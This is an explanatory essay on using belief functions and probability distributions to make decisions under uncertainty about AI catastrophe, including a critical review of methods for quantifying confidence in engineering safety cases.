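Yager's rule produces the triplet [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] for Lohn's two experts who put the probability of catastrophe at 15% and 20%. Suppose that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, in any unit, and that a precaution would certainly prevent it but cause a loss of 10. Without the precaution, the expected loss is 0.03 × 100 = 3 if none of the 0.29 assigned to ignorance belongs to catastrophe, and 0.32 × 100 = 32 if all of it does. The precaution is worth taking at any probability above 10%, and the interval runs from 3% to 32%, so the interval alone doesn't decide the matter.

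### Deciding with the whole interval

Most of the methods that Denœux (2018) reviews in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* assign one loss to each set of outcomes, then average these losses, weighted by mass. Here the 0.03 on catastrophe gets a loss of 100 and the 0.68 on no catastrophe gets a loss of 0. These methods differ only in the loss they assign to the 0.29 on the whole frame, which is consistent with either outcome.

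The *worst-case* criterion counts the 0.29 as a loss of 100. The total is 32, so the company should buy the precaution. The *best-case* criterion counts it as 0, which gives 3, so the company should not. The *Hurwicz criterion* mixes the two, using a pessimism index α between 0 and 1:

expected loss = α × 32 + (1 − α) × 3 = 3 + 29α

This exceeds 10 when α is above 7/29, or about 0.24. One interpretation, which Denœux credits to Strat, is that α is the decision-maker's own probability that the ambiguity will resolve badly. The decision-maker then supplies the probability that the experts declined to give. That seems a fair division of labour, since whoever answers for the loss should decide how cautious to be. The company doesn't need an exact α. *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) allows for a range of attitudes. If the company's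 α is between 0.3 and 0.6, its expected loss without the precaution is between 11.7 and 20.4, so it should pay the 10.

The best argument for this family of criteria comes from Jaffray, who extended the usual axioms of expected utility to belief functions. He added the axiom that, when people know only the set of possible outcomes for each option, they should prefer the option whose worst and best outcomes are both at least as good. Only the worst and best outcomes in each set therefore matter. His general version lets α vary with the stakes, so a company could be more pessimistic about catastrophes than about lost files.

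Another criterion minimises regret, the difference between the actual loss and the smallest loss the company could have had. Without the precaution, the regret is 90 if a catastrophe happens and 0 if not. With it, the regret is 0 if a catastrophe happens and 10 if not. Using the larger regret for the uncommitted 0.29 gives an average regret of 28.8 without the precaution and 9.7 with it, which favours buying the precaution. But Denœux shows that adding a new option can reverse how this criterion ranks two old ones, which is hard to defend.

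The company could also leave the options unranked. Under *strong dominance*, one option beats another only if its highest expected loss is no greater than the other's lowest. Neither doing nothing, with an expected loss of 3 to 32, nor the precaution with a certain cost of 10 beats the other under this test. The test is often too strict. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs 2 and reduces the loss from a catastrophe to 30. Its expected loss is between 2.9 and 11.6, which overlaps with 3 to 32, yet it is better than doing nothing at every probability from 0.03 to 0.32. The *maximality* criterion compares options at the same probability, so it ranks the cheaper precaution above doing nothing. It still can't rank the precaution costing 10 against doing nothing, and waiting for a ranking has the same effect as choosing to do nothing for now.

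All of these criteria assume that the loss of 100 is known. Shafer objected that people who put a value on an outcome are already guessing what would follow from it. In a paper written in 1982 and published in 2016, he proposed weighting goals instead. For each goal, an option scores the goal's weight times the sum of the belief and the plausibility that the option achieves it, and these scores are added together. If avoiding catastrophe has a weight of 10 and saving the money has a weight of 1, doing nothing scores 10 × (0.68 + 0.97) + 1 × 2 = 18.5. The precaution scores 10 × 2 = 20, so it is narrowly the better option.

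### Converting the interval to one probability

Instead of choosing a criterion, an analyst can turn the triplet into a probability and calculate the expected loss in the usual way. The *pignistic probability*, which Smets named after the Latin word for a bet, splits the mass on each set equally among its members:

BetP(x) = Σ m(A) / |A|, where the sum runs over all sets A that contain x, and |A| is the number of answers in A.

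For catastrophe this gives 0.03 + 0.29 / 2 = 0.175. The *plausibility transform* rescales the plausibilities of the single answers so that they add up to one, giving 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.97), or about 0.25. Lohn's conversion, C / (C + N), rescales the beliefs in the same way, giving 0.03 / 0.71, or about 0.04.

| Conversion | Probability for [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] | Expected loss | Buy the precaution? | Probability for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] |
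|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pignistic | 0.175 | 17.5 | Yes | 0.50 |
| Plausibility transform | 0.25 | 25 | Yes | 0.50 |
| C / (C + N) | 0.04 | 4 | No | 0.25 |

Each conversion fixes a value of the pessimism index α. For the triplet [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], the pignistic probability assigns half of the ignorance to catastrophe, the plausibility transform about three quarters, and Lohn's conversion about 4%. An analyst who uses one of these conversions has therefore chosen α without asking the decision-maker.

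For the triplet with high ignorance, all three conversions favour a precaution costing 10 but disagree about one costing 30. Lohn's conversion is sensitive to small changes here because it uses only the 0.004 of mass that isn't ignorance. If the expert moved 0.007 from ignorance to "no catastrophe", Lohn's probability would drop from 0.25 to 0.09, and the precaution costing 10 would no longer be worth buying. The pignistic probability would stay at about 0.50.

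Converting the interval to C / (C + N) makes sense if the known part of the evidence is a fair sample of the whole. For Lohn's die with three hidden faces, this gives 1/3, the answer of a player who assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. A similar assumption is harder to justify for the unknown evidence about AI catastrophes.

In a footnote, Lohn says that ignorance is in effect a uniform prior of 0.5. But using Dempster's rule to combine the triplet with a prior of 0.5 gives 0.25, the same result as the plausibility transform. Yager's rule is cautious because it moves conflict to ignorance, but Lohn's conversion ignores that conflict and so gives the same 0.042 as Dempster's rule.

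With more than two answers, the general version of this conversion rescales the beliefs in single answers to sum to 1. *The intersection probability* (2022) calls the result the relative belief of singletons and treats it as the counterpart of the plausibility transform. Cobb and Shenoy (2003), in *On Transforming Belief Function Models to Probability Models*, reject the conversion because it disregards all mass on larger sets and gives no result when no single answer has any mass. For example, Expert 1 on the company's AI agent put 0.3 on destroyed data and the rest on larger sets, so the conversion gives destroyed data a probability of 1.

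Smets's main argument for the pignistic probability concerns a coin toss. Cobb and Shenoy discuss an example in which a crime boss has three assassins, Peter, Paul and Mary. He tosses a fair coin and sends Mary if it lands heads. If it lands tails, he sends Peter or Paul, and nobody knows how he chooses. The masses are 0.5 on Mary and 0.5 on "Peter or Paul".

In *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model* (2000), Smets argues that converting the beliefs for heads and tails to probabilities and then averaging them should give the same result as averaging the beliefs first and then converting. The pignistic probability of Mary is 1/2 either way. The plausibility transform gives Mary 1/2 if the averaging comes last but 1/3 if it comes first, because all three assassins then have a plausibility of 0.5. Smets shows that, under two technical conditions that are easy to accept, only the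 pignistic conversion meets this requirement. The argument is strong, since giving Mary 1/3 ignores the fact that the coin is fair.

**The case for the plausibility transform.** Its main advantage is that it agrees with Dempster's rule. An analyst can combine the experts' masses first and convert the result, or convert each expert's masses and multiply the probabilities as in Bayes' theorem. For Lohn's two experts with 30% reliability, whose triplets are [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7], the results are:

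| Conversion | Combine, then convert | Convert, then combine |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility transform | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Pignistic | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| C / (C + N) | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The difference can reverse a conclusion. In another of Cobb and Shenoy's examples, 30 sensors report whether a target is a friend or a foe. Eleven work 99% of the time and the others 90%. Ten of the better sensors and one of the others report a friend, while the remaining 19 report a foe. Dempster's rule makes a friend about 10 times as likely as a foe, and the plausibility transform preserves this. Converting each report to a pignistic probability before combining them makes a foe about 11 times as likely as a friend.

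*Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018) notes that Voorbraak originally developed the plausibility transform to save computation. Denœux considers it suitable for approximating a belief function but knows of no argument for using it to make decisions. The transform's agreement with Dempster's rule also helps little in the precaution example, because the triplet came from Yager's rule.

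### The probability depends on the list

The pignistic conversion makes the probability of failure depend on how the possible answers are listed, a dependence that belief functions avoid. With no evidence, it gives every answer the same probability, so listing more types of failure raises the total probability of failure.

The same happens when there is some evidence. The table shows what happens to the triplet [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] if an analyst splits "catastrophe" into several kinds that the evidence doesn't distinguish:

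| List of answers | Pignistic probability, no evidence | Pignistic probability for the triplet | Plausibility transform for the triplet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, or none | 0.50 | 0.175 | 0.25 |
| Three kinds of catastrophe, or none | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 24 kinds of catastrophe, or none | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.89 |

The plausibility transform is even more sensitive than the pignistic conversion. With 24 kinds, it gives catastrophe a probability of 0.89, although its plausibility is 0.32. Cobb and Shenoy don't think a probability has to lie between belief and plausibility, but a company would struggle to explain a figure this far above the upper end of its own interval.

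Splitting "no catastrophe" has the opposite effect. If the analyst divides it into four kinds of safe outcome, the pignistic probability of catastrophe falls to 0.03 + 0.29 / 5 = 0.088, and the company should no longer buy the precaution. Denœux cites a proof by Wilson that the lowest and highest pignistic expectations over all ways of splitting the outcomes are the best-case and worst-case figures. The choice of outcome list can therefore change the decision just as the pessimism index can, but nobody has to justify it as an attitude to risk.

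Smets addresses this by fixing a *betting frame* before converting beliefs to probabilities. The frame groups two outcomes into one answer if every bet must treat them alike. This works well for the precaution, which needs only two answers because it prevents every kind of catastrophe, but less well for a company with several decisions to make. With no evidence, the company would put the chance of a serious failure at 0.5 when deciding whether to switch its agent off, and at 0.75 when choosing between backups and email filters.

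### Bets that lose for certain

Smets wanted probabilities for decisions because of an old argument about betting. Suppose someone sets prices at which they will buy or sell two tickets, one that pays 1 if there is a catastrophe and one that pays 1 if there isn't. If the prices are the beliefs 0.03 and 0.68, a bookmaker can buy both tickets for 0.71 and collect 1 whatever happens, so the other person loses 0.29. If the prices are the plausibilities 0.32 and 0.97, the bookmaker can sell both tickets for 1.29 and pay back only 1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the argument to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned only in passing that anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability is open to such a loss.

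The Dutch book argument assumes that people buy and sell at the same price. Someone who pays at most 0.03 for the catastrophe ticket and sells it for no less than 0.32 is safe from a sure loss. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) and *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions* (2017) derive belief functions from betting theorems that resemble the Dutch book theorem. Cuzzolin reports another answer, by Dubucs and Shafer. They interpret degrees of belief as a judgement that no strategy for exploiting bets at those prices would multiply the money it risks by a large factor, rather than as offers to bet. These answers defend the theory, but a company still has to decide whether to buy the precaution.

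Smets replies that people hold their beliefs as belief functions and form a probability, called the pignistic probability, only when they have to bet or decide. Since this probability obeys the ordinary rules of probability, a bookmaker can't exploit bets that someone makes at one time on one frame.

Bets on two frames can together guarantee a loss. Smets describes a power-plant guard who sees two unfamiliar alarms. One means that circuit C is in state C1 or C2, and the other that circuit D is in state D1, D2 or D3. The guard knows nothing about either circuit, so he gives C1 a probability of 1/2 and D1 a probability of 1/3. He then reads in the manual that C1 and D1 always occur together. Smets says this should change neither probability, because they belong to different betting frames. But if the guard bought a ticket on C1 for 1/2 and sold one on D1 for 1/3, the payouts would cancel and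 he would lose 1/6 for certain. To avoid this, he has to use a single frame for all bets that are open at once.

*The Vulnerability of the Transferable Belief Model to Dutch Books* (Snow, 1998) disputes that Smets's two layers prevent sure losses. According to Denœux, Smets submitted a rebuttal that the journal never published, and the exchange deserves another look.

Bets made over time cause more trouble. Suppose the police are about to find out whether Peter was the killer. The pignistic probabilities are 0.5 for Mary and 0.25 each for Peter and Paul. Someone who bets at these rates buys one ticket for 0.50 that pays 1 if Mary was the killer, and another for 0.125 that pays 0.5 if Peter was.

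If it was Peter, the half ticket pays 0.50. If the police clear Peter, Dempster's rule moves the mass on "Peter or Paul" to Paul and leaves Mary's probability at 0.5, so the bettor sells the ticket on Mary for 0.50. Either way, the bettor has paid 0.625 and received 0.50. The loss arises because Mary's probability stays at 0.5 under Dempster's rule, whereas ordinary conditioning of the old pignistic probabilities would have raised it to 2/3.

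Cobb and Shenoy object to separating the layers for this reason. In their view, people keep reasoning after they start deciding, because each decision affects what they learn next. The plausibility transform avoids this loss, since it gives each assassin 1/3 at first and Mary and Paul 1/2 each after Peter's release. But if a fair coin decides whether Mary is the assassin, anyone who sells tickets on her at 1/3 will lose 1/6 per ticket on average.

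Few companies will meet a bookmaker who exploits them like this, but a company that buys safeguards and then reviews them after each incident report could waste money in a similar way. It can reduce that risk by deciding in advance what it will do after each possible report.

### Which number has to pass a risk threshold?

According to MIT, most established frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% probability of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and make mitigation mandatory. Jackson and colleagues link the idea of intolerable risk to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which ban the weapons outright instead of managing the risk.

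If the triplet [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] describes the next five years, its belief is below the 10% line and its plausibility is above it. A single probability can hide this problem. The MIT panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities could reflect a belief of 0.215 with no ignorance, or a belief of 0.01 and a plausibility of 0.42 if the experts split their ignorance evenly.

Suppose mitigation becomes mandatory only when *belief* reaches 10%. Anyone who wants mitigation then has to produce evidence of danger. An untested system has a belief of 0, so it needs no mitigation, which rewards developers for testing as little as possible.

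If the *plausibility* of catastrophe has to stay below 10%, the developer has to produce enough evidence of safety to put a weight of more than 0.90 on "no catastrophe". An untested system fails this test. A system also fails if its only support is one expert who is certain it is safe but whom the regulator considers 30% reliable, because the plausibility of catastrophe is still 0.70. Under Dempster's rule, it would take seven such experts with independent evidence to bring it down to 0.08. If all seven had relied on the same report and the regulator treated them as independent, it would approve the system on the strength of that one report.

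Plausibility is the better basis for deciding whether a risk is tolerable. If the evidence allows a 32% chance of catastrophe, it doesn't show that the chance is below 10%. The developer is also usually best placed to run the missing tests. But failing to show that a system is safe doesn't show that it is dangerous, and it can't justify every precaution.

Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and motivate more aggressive policy. Taken alone, such numbers would justify almost any precaution. For the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the worst-case criterion would justify spending 99 to prevent a loss of 100, despite almost no evidence. The same would be true of any conceivable disaster that nobody has studied.

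Suppose there are 24 possible failures, only one of which can happen, and no evidence about any of them. A regulator who judges each precaution separately would take all 24 at a cost of 10 each, spending 240 to prevent a loss of at most 100. The precautions may also have unstudied dangers. If banning a system could lead to a loss of 100, the plausibility of disaster under a ban is also close to 1, and a regulator using the worst-case criterion no longer has a reason to prefer the ban.

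It seems better to use both belief and plausibility. A belief above 10% would require strong measures, including a ban if nothing milder works. A plausibility below 10% would let the developer proceed. If 10% lies between them, the developer would have to gather the missing evidence by a deadline and meanwhile take precautions whose cost is proportionate to the risk.

The regulator could set that proportion by publishing a pessimism index. An index of 0.3 would justify spending up to 11.7 for the triplet [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] and up to about 30 for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The regulator would then be treating ignorance as a reason for caution, up to a limit that the public could see and dispute.

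## How has the method fared in safety engineering?

Before a dangerous system goes into service, its developer often has to give a regulator a safety case. Its main claim, such as "the system is safe enough to operate", rests on smaller claims, which rest on evidence such as test reports. An assessor has to decide whether the argument is convincing enough. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed ways to calculate how convincing such an argument is, several of which use belief functions. Safety engineers therefore have much more experience with the method than AI risk researchers do.

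### Carrying the numbers up to the main claim

The assessor first gives each item of evidence a degree of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. This is Lohn's confidence triplet applied to a claim of safety, so belief now counts in the system's favour. The assessor then uses a rule for each type of step in the argument to calculate the same three numbers for the claims above.

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, rework an example that Ayoub and three colleagues published in 2013. The claim is that a certain hazard has a probability below one in a million. A fault tree analysis supports it with [0.7, 0.1, 0.2] and test results support it with [0.5, 0.2, 0.3]. Both bear on the same claim, so the technique combines them with Dempster's rule:

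- belief: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66
- disbelief: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.09
- uncertainty: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06
- conflict: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19

Dividing the first three by 1 − 0.19 gives [0.815, 0.111, 0.074]. The calculation requires independent evidence, but Ayoub and colleagues admit that the evidence in safety arguments often isn't independent. For instance, the fault tree and the tests might both rely on the same faulty specification.

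One level up, the claim that *all* hazards are under control depends on this claim and on a second claim, about another hazard, with values [0.8, 0.1, 0.1]. Because the two claims cover different parts of the problem, the technique averages their values instead, with equal weights. The result for the main claim is [0.807, 0.106, 0.087].

Some techniques replace Dempster's rule with *subjective logic*, a closely related method developed by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang. Jøsang calls a triplet an "opinion" and treats it as a number of favourable and unfavourable observations. In the version that Duan and colleagues applied to safety cases, the favourable count is belief divided by uncertainty, and the unfavourable count is disbelief divided by uncertainty. The fault tree therefore counts as 3.5 favourable observations and 0.5 unfavourable ones, and the tests count as 1.67 and 0.67. Jøsang's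 *consensus operator* adds these counts and converts the totals back into a triplet, [0.70, 0.16, 0.14]. This is more cautious than Dempster's rule because it keeps conflicting evidence in the totals instead of discarding the conflict.

*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) simplifies the triplet by assuming that no item of evidence in a safety case can be false. Disbelief is then always 0, and uncertainty is 1 minus the confidence. If two independent items support a claim with confidence 0.75 and 0.5, the confidence in the claim is 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. The assumption leaves an assessor who has seen a failed test with no way to enter it.

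### What the NASA review found

Graydon and Holloway of NASA's Langley Research Center reviewed twelve techniques for quantifying confidence in safety cases. Six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a close relative, five used Bayesian networks (diagrams of linked probabilities), and one used weighted averages. Where they could, the reviewers reproduced each technique's published example, altered it slightly and checked whether the new result was plausible.

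They found counterexamples to nine techniques, including five of the six in the Dempster-Shafer family. They could not test the other three because two, including the one by Guiochet and colleagues, had no worked example that anyone could reproduce, and the third had an example too unclear to vary.

For Ayoub's technique, Graydon and Holloway extended the example from two hazards to 21. Twenty have formal proofs that the design eliminates them, each rated [0.8, 0.1, 0.1], and the last is covered by the fault tree and the tests. They then supposed that one of the proofs shows nothing because someone typed the wrong premises into the proof software, and they rated that proof [0.05, 0.9, 0.05]. In another version, all the proofs are sound, but the system's operating history shows the last hazard occurring far more often than the limit allows.

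| Situation | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 hazards have good evidence | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| The proof for one hazard is void | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| One hazard occurs far too often | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |
| One proof is void, and 19 other hazards count as one | 0.555 | 0.370 | 0.075 |

The second row is an average of twenty good scores and one very low one: (19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765. A void proof is missing evidence, not evidence of danger, so [0.05, 0.05, 0.9] would describe it better, but the belief would still be 0.765. Ayoub and colleagues reject an argument when its uncertainty is very high compared with its belief. The first three systems all pass that test, although one has a hazard known to be out of control. Graydon and Holloway found that six of the twelve techniques let good evidence mask missing or adverse evidence in ways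 like this.

The last row shows a different problem, which Graydon and Holloway found in three techniques. Engineers can often describe the same dangerous states as one broad hazard or as many narrow ones. Merging 19 of the hazards changes nothing about the system or the evidence, yet belief drops from 0.765 to 0.555. Graydon and Holloway print a much lower figure, 0.079, and conclude that the technique would now reject the system. But they divided the total for three hazards by 21 instead of 3. With the correct figures, belief still drops, but uncertainty stays low enough that the system would pass as before.

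An assessor could remove it by giving the merged hazard 19 times the weight of the others, which brings the belief back to 0.765. Someone would then have to justify the weights, and the published examples use equal weights.

Averaging caused both problems, and averaging has little to do with belief functions. If the claim is that every hazard is under control, and the evidence for each is independent, the theory requires multiplying the values for the hazards. But even the first row then has a belief of only 0.8²⁰ × 0.815, or 0.009, and a plausibility of 0.11. For a belief of 0.9 in the main claim, assessors would need a belief of about 0.995 that each of the 21 hazards is under control. Few assessors can tell 0.995 from 0.98, but using 0.98 for every hazard would lower the belief in the main claim to 0.65.

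Cyra and Górski's technique does multiply in such steps, and it has the opposite fault to Ayoub's. In one of Graydon and Holloway's examples, an assessor is certain that four of twenty hazards are under control, has "very high" confidence about thirteen and "high" confidence about three. The technique gives "very low" confidence in the system's safety. It gives the same result when the assessor is certain about nineteen hazards and has almost no evidence about the twentieth. A regulator who rejected the second system because of this result would have to reject the first as well.

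Dempster's rule can also hide a bad result if an assessor uses it to combine separate requirements. Zeng, Lu and Zhong apply a modified version to an engine whose software has to meet four requirements. When the evidence for all four is excellent, 0.988 of the mass for the main claim falls on "very high confidence". When the evidence for one of them is almost worthless, the figure is still 0.973. The rule treats the evidence for the four requirements as if it all concerned a single fact, so the three strong results outweigh the weak one. An analyst who combined judgements about an AI agent's deletions, leaks and disobedience in this way would make the same mistake.

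Subjective logic did no better in an example about an airport X-ray scanner. Graydon and Holloway assigned [0.95, 0, 0.05] to proofs supporting the scanner's software and [0, 0.95, 0.05] to a failed test that counted against it. The consensus operator combines these into [0.49, 0.49, 0.03]. A working timer interlock also supports the main claim, that the scanner can't give people too much radiation, so belief in that claim is 0.90. Engineers would normally investigate a failed test before trusting the software, but a belief of 0.90 wouldn't prompt them to.

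Some failures came from the questions an assessor has to answer. Nair and colleagues use a checklist to judge a hazard log, the record of the dangers that engineers have identified. The assessor must say whether the person who checked the log was independent of its author, whether there are records of who attended the workshops, and whether there is information on the staff's competence. The last question covers only whether the information exists, so two engineers with a documented history of incompetence would still earn full marks.

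The Bayesian techniques had similar problems. In one, lowering confidence from 99.9% to 0.1% that the list of hazards was complete reduced confidence in safety only from 90% to 86%. The review is therefore evidence against calculating confidence in general, and gives little reason to prefer probabilities to belief functions. It also can't show how often the techniques go wrong, because Graydon and Holloway looked for cases where they would. They argue that the burden of proof lies with the techniques' inventors, and that nobody should base a decision to operate a critical system on the results without much better evidence that the results are trustworthy.

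### Two tests with people

Only two of the twelve techniques came with an empirical test. For the first test, Cyra and Górski recruited 31 final-year master's students in information technology and gave them a two-hour lecture. The students worked in three groups, one for each type of argument step, and each student assessed five simple arguments. They were given ratings for the premises and rated the conclusion on two scales. One scale had four decisions, from "rejectable" to "acceptable", and the other had six levels of confidence, from none to "for sure".

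The students' ratings differed from the technique's by 0.66 to 1.10 categories, depending on the scale and the type of step. These are root-mean-square differences, which give large errors extra weight. When students rated the same conclusion twice, their two answers differed by 0.62 to 1.03 categories. The technique therefore predicted a student's answer about as well as the student's earlier answer did.

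That is a respectable result for a model of how people judge a single step. But Cyra and Górski had used the same answers to set the technique's scaling functions, and Graydon and Holloway found no sign that Cyra and Górski had checked the technique on fresh data. The students also never judged a complete safety case, in which errors of about one category could build up from step to step. The experiment can't show whether anyone's ratings were right, because the arguments had no known answers. If people tend to rate weak arguments too highly, a technique fitted to their judgements will do the same.

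Nair and colleagues surveyed 21 safety experts, some they had picked themselves and others they had found through LinkedIn. After watching a presentation of the technique, four experts strongly agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence, nine agreed and eight were neutral. This shows that a majority found the idea appealing, but it is very weak evidence about accuracy, because the experts had no data on how the technique performs, and people who have just watched a presentation may want to please the presenters.

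### Replies since 2016

Guiochet has since worked with Idmessaoud and Dubois on a revised Dempster-Shafer method that allows for disbelief. The assessor gives each item of evidence a decision and a degree of confidence in that decision. Other numbers measure how far a true premise supports the claim above it and how far a false one counts against that claim. Unlike an average, this at least lets an assessor record that a claim fails when one premise fails.

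The method requires many inputs. In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) count four values for each item of evidence and at least three for each step, so an argument with 200 items and 100 steps would need at least 1,100 numbers. Idmessaoud and colleagues noticed that multiplying many fractions distorts confidence as it moves up the argument, and proposed a variant that uses *possibilistic logic*, which works with possibility and necessity.

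*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) mentions this work in a survey of methods, along with Herd and colleagues' use of subjective logic for part of a safety argument about how a self-driving vehicle perceives its surroundings. Machine-learning components suit subjective logic in one respect, because developers can run them on thousands of test images and count the successes and failures. But those counts describe performance on the test images, and the assessor still has to judge how well the images represent real driving conditions.

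Diemert and colleagues also interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases or similar arguments. They mostly relied on peer review, checklists, and deliberately looking for *defeaters*, specific reasons why a claim might be false. They preferred such qualitative methods and worried that calculations would take extra work and produce results that were hard to interpret or trust. The interviewers recruited from their own professional networks, so the sample may not be typical.

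Diemert and Weber designed the language Certus in response to such complaints. It replaces numbers with words such as "low" and "very high", each of which stands for a fuzzy set, a range of values with blurred edges. Engineers write their own rule for each step, for example that if either of two premises is "low", the conclusion is "low" too. Such a rule would prevent masking. But Certus also has a built-in averaging function, which would rate a conclusion "high" if twenty premises were "very high" and one was "zero". Diemert and Weber have tried Certus on a fragment of an argument about a car's cruise control, and user studies are still to come.

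Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, go further and drop degrees of confidence. Each claim is true, false or uncertain, and counts as true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong. Their example is a machine-learning tool that finds cracks in photographs. It matched human experts on the same images, but the experts might find more cracks when they inspect the real object. That one doubt makes the main claim uncertain, however good the other evidence is. The method prevents any gap from being masked, but it doesn't show which gaps matter most. It has not yet been tried on a real safety case.

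Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, return to ordinary probability. They first ask whether the argument is logically sound and whether anyone can find a defeater that still stands. Only an argument that survives both checks gets a number. The assessor then chooses a formula that matches the way the claims fit together, and the choice matters a great deal. Three claims with confidence 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 can give almost any result above one half:

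| How the three claims fit together | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|
| All must hold, and nobody knows how they are related | at least 0.55 |
| All must hold, and they are independent | 0.61 |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the problem | 0.85 |
| All address the same doubts with fully overlapping evidence | 0.90 |
| All address the same doubts with independent evidence | 0.997 |

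One example comes from a 2025 paper on safety cases for frontier AI. The claim is that a developer would take a dangerous AI system offline within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. The developer must detect the attack, update the safety case and then remove the system. The assessors' confidence in these steps was 48%, 81% and 56% respectively. Each step depends on the one before it, so the right overall confidence is the product, 22%. Averaging them would have given 62%.

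Bloomfield and Rushby say that their method escapes Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. It does, mainly because of the checks that come before the averaging. For the 21 hazards with the void proof, their averaging formula would give about 0.77, much the same as Ayoub's technique. But no assessor would accept a claim with a confidence of 0.05 as true, so the argument would fail before anyone calculated the average. This approach is sensible, and an analyst could run the same checks before a belief-function calculation. The checks protect less well against a claim that is merely shaky. If the assessor accepts a claim at 0.6 among twenty strong ones, the average will still be high.

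The method is also sensitive to how engineers divide the hazards. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten claims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because a good argument divides naturally and smaller bodies of evidence deserve less confidence. That may be true of an aircraft, whose parts are shown in design drawings, but it is less convincing for an AI agent, whose possible failures have no natural divisions.

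They see no use for Dempster-Shafer theory in their framework because, they argue, earlier techniques used it to check the logic, weigh the objections and measure the strength of the argument all at once. The criticism is fair, but their own figures don't distinguish evidence of danger from a lack of testing.

### Panels of real experts

Other engineers and scientists have used belief functions to combine expert judgements without a safety case. In aerospace, for example, Bondi's questionnaire for NASA experts concerned a spacecraft that was still a design in 2007, so there were no flights to compare their answers with.

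Minh Ha-Duong's climate study, *Hierarchical fusion of expert opinions in the Transferable Belief Model* (2008), is closer to the problem of AI risk because its experts belonged to rival schools of thought. It used 1995 interviews in which 16 experts estimated *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Ha-Duong converted their probabilities into belief functions and grouped the experts by school. He applied the cautious rule within each school and the disjunctive rule between schools, so a view gains no weight from having more supporters.

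Ha-Duong compared the result with later research and found that a climate sensitivity below 1.5°C had become less plausible since 1995. The comparison is between old judgements and newer estimates because nobody can yet observe the eventual warming directly.

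## Would probabilities serve better, and can either be checked?

The record from safety engineering doesn't show that belief functions give better answers than probabilities. Many statisticians would reject Lohn's starting point, that a probability can't show how much an expert doesn't know. An expert can say how likely each possible failure rate is, instead of giving a single figure such as 25%. The result is a *distribution over probabilities*, which is narrow if the expert knows a lot and wide if not.

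### Ignorance as a spread

The usual choice is a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. Its two parameters work roughly like counts of past failures and of past runs without failure. Beta(1, 3) and Beta(100, 300) both have a mean of 0.25, so an expert who holds either one would give 25% as a single probability. They differ in almost every other way:

| | Beta(1, 3) | Beta(100, 300) |
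|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Middle 90% of the curve | 0.02 to 0.63 | 0.21 to 0.29 |
| Mean after one more run, which fails | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Mean after ten more runs without failure | 0.07 | 0.24 |

Lohn's triplets [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] and [0.25, 0.75, 0] show a similar contrast, since C / (C + N) is 0.25 for both. A distribution therefore fixes most of the problems he finds with a single figure of 25%.

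The two methods do treat ignorance differently when someone has to decide. Suppose a failure would cost 100 and a precaution costs 30. Expected loss depends only on the mean, so it is 25 for both Beta distributions, and the company shouldn't buy the precaution yet. The company needs the spread to decide whether to run a test first. If the expert holds Beta(1, 3), a failure in a harmless trial run would raise the expected loss to 40, and buying the precaution would then save 10. The trial has a 25% chance of failing, so it is worth up to 2.5. Under Beta(100, 300), a failed trial would raise the expected loss only to 25.2, still below 30, so the trial is worth nothing.

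With the triplets, ignorance can be a reason to take the precaution. A pessimism index just above 0.3 justifies it for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], but no index justifies it for [0.25, 0.75, 0]. A probabilist would object that caution should be reflected in the size of the losses, not in the odds.

### What AI risk models do now

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) already uses distributions in this way. It breaks a risk such as ransomware down into the number of attackers, how many attacks each attempts per year, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. For each quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range.

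The researchers fit a Beta distribution to the answers about probabilities and a related distribution to the answers about numbers and damage. They then run a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which repeatedly draws a value for every quantity and calculates the annual damage. Each draw uses the answers of one expert chosen at random, so disagreement between experts widens the range of results. Ten experts who read the same report can't combine to produce near certainty, as they can under Dempster's rule, but ten experts with separate evidence don't reinforce one another either.

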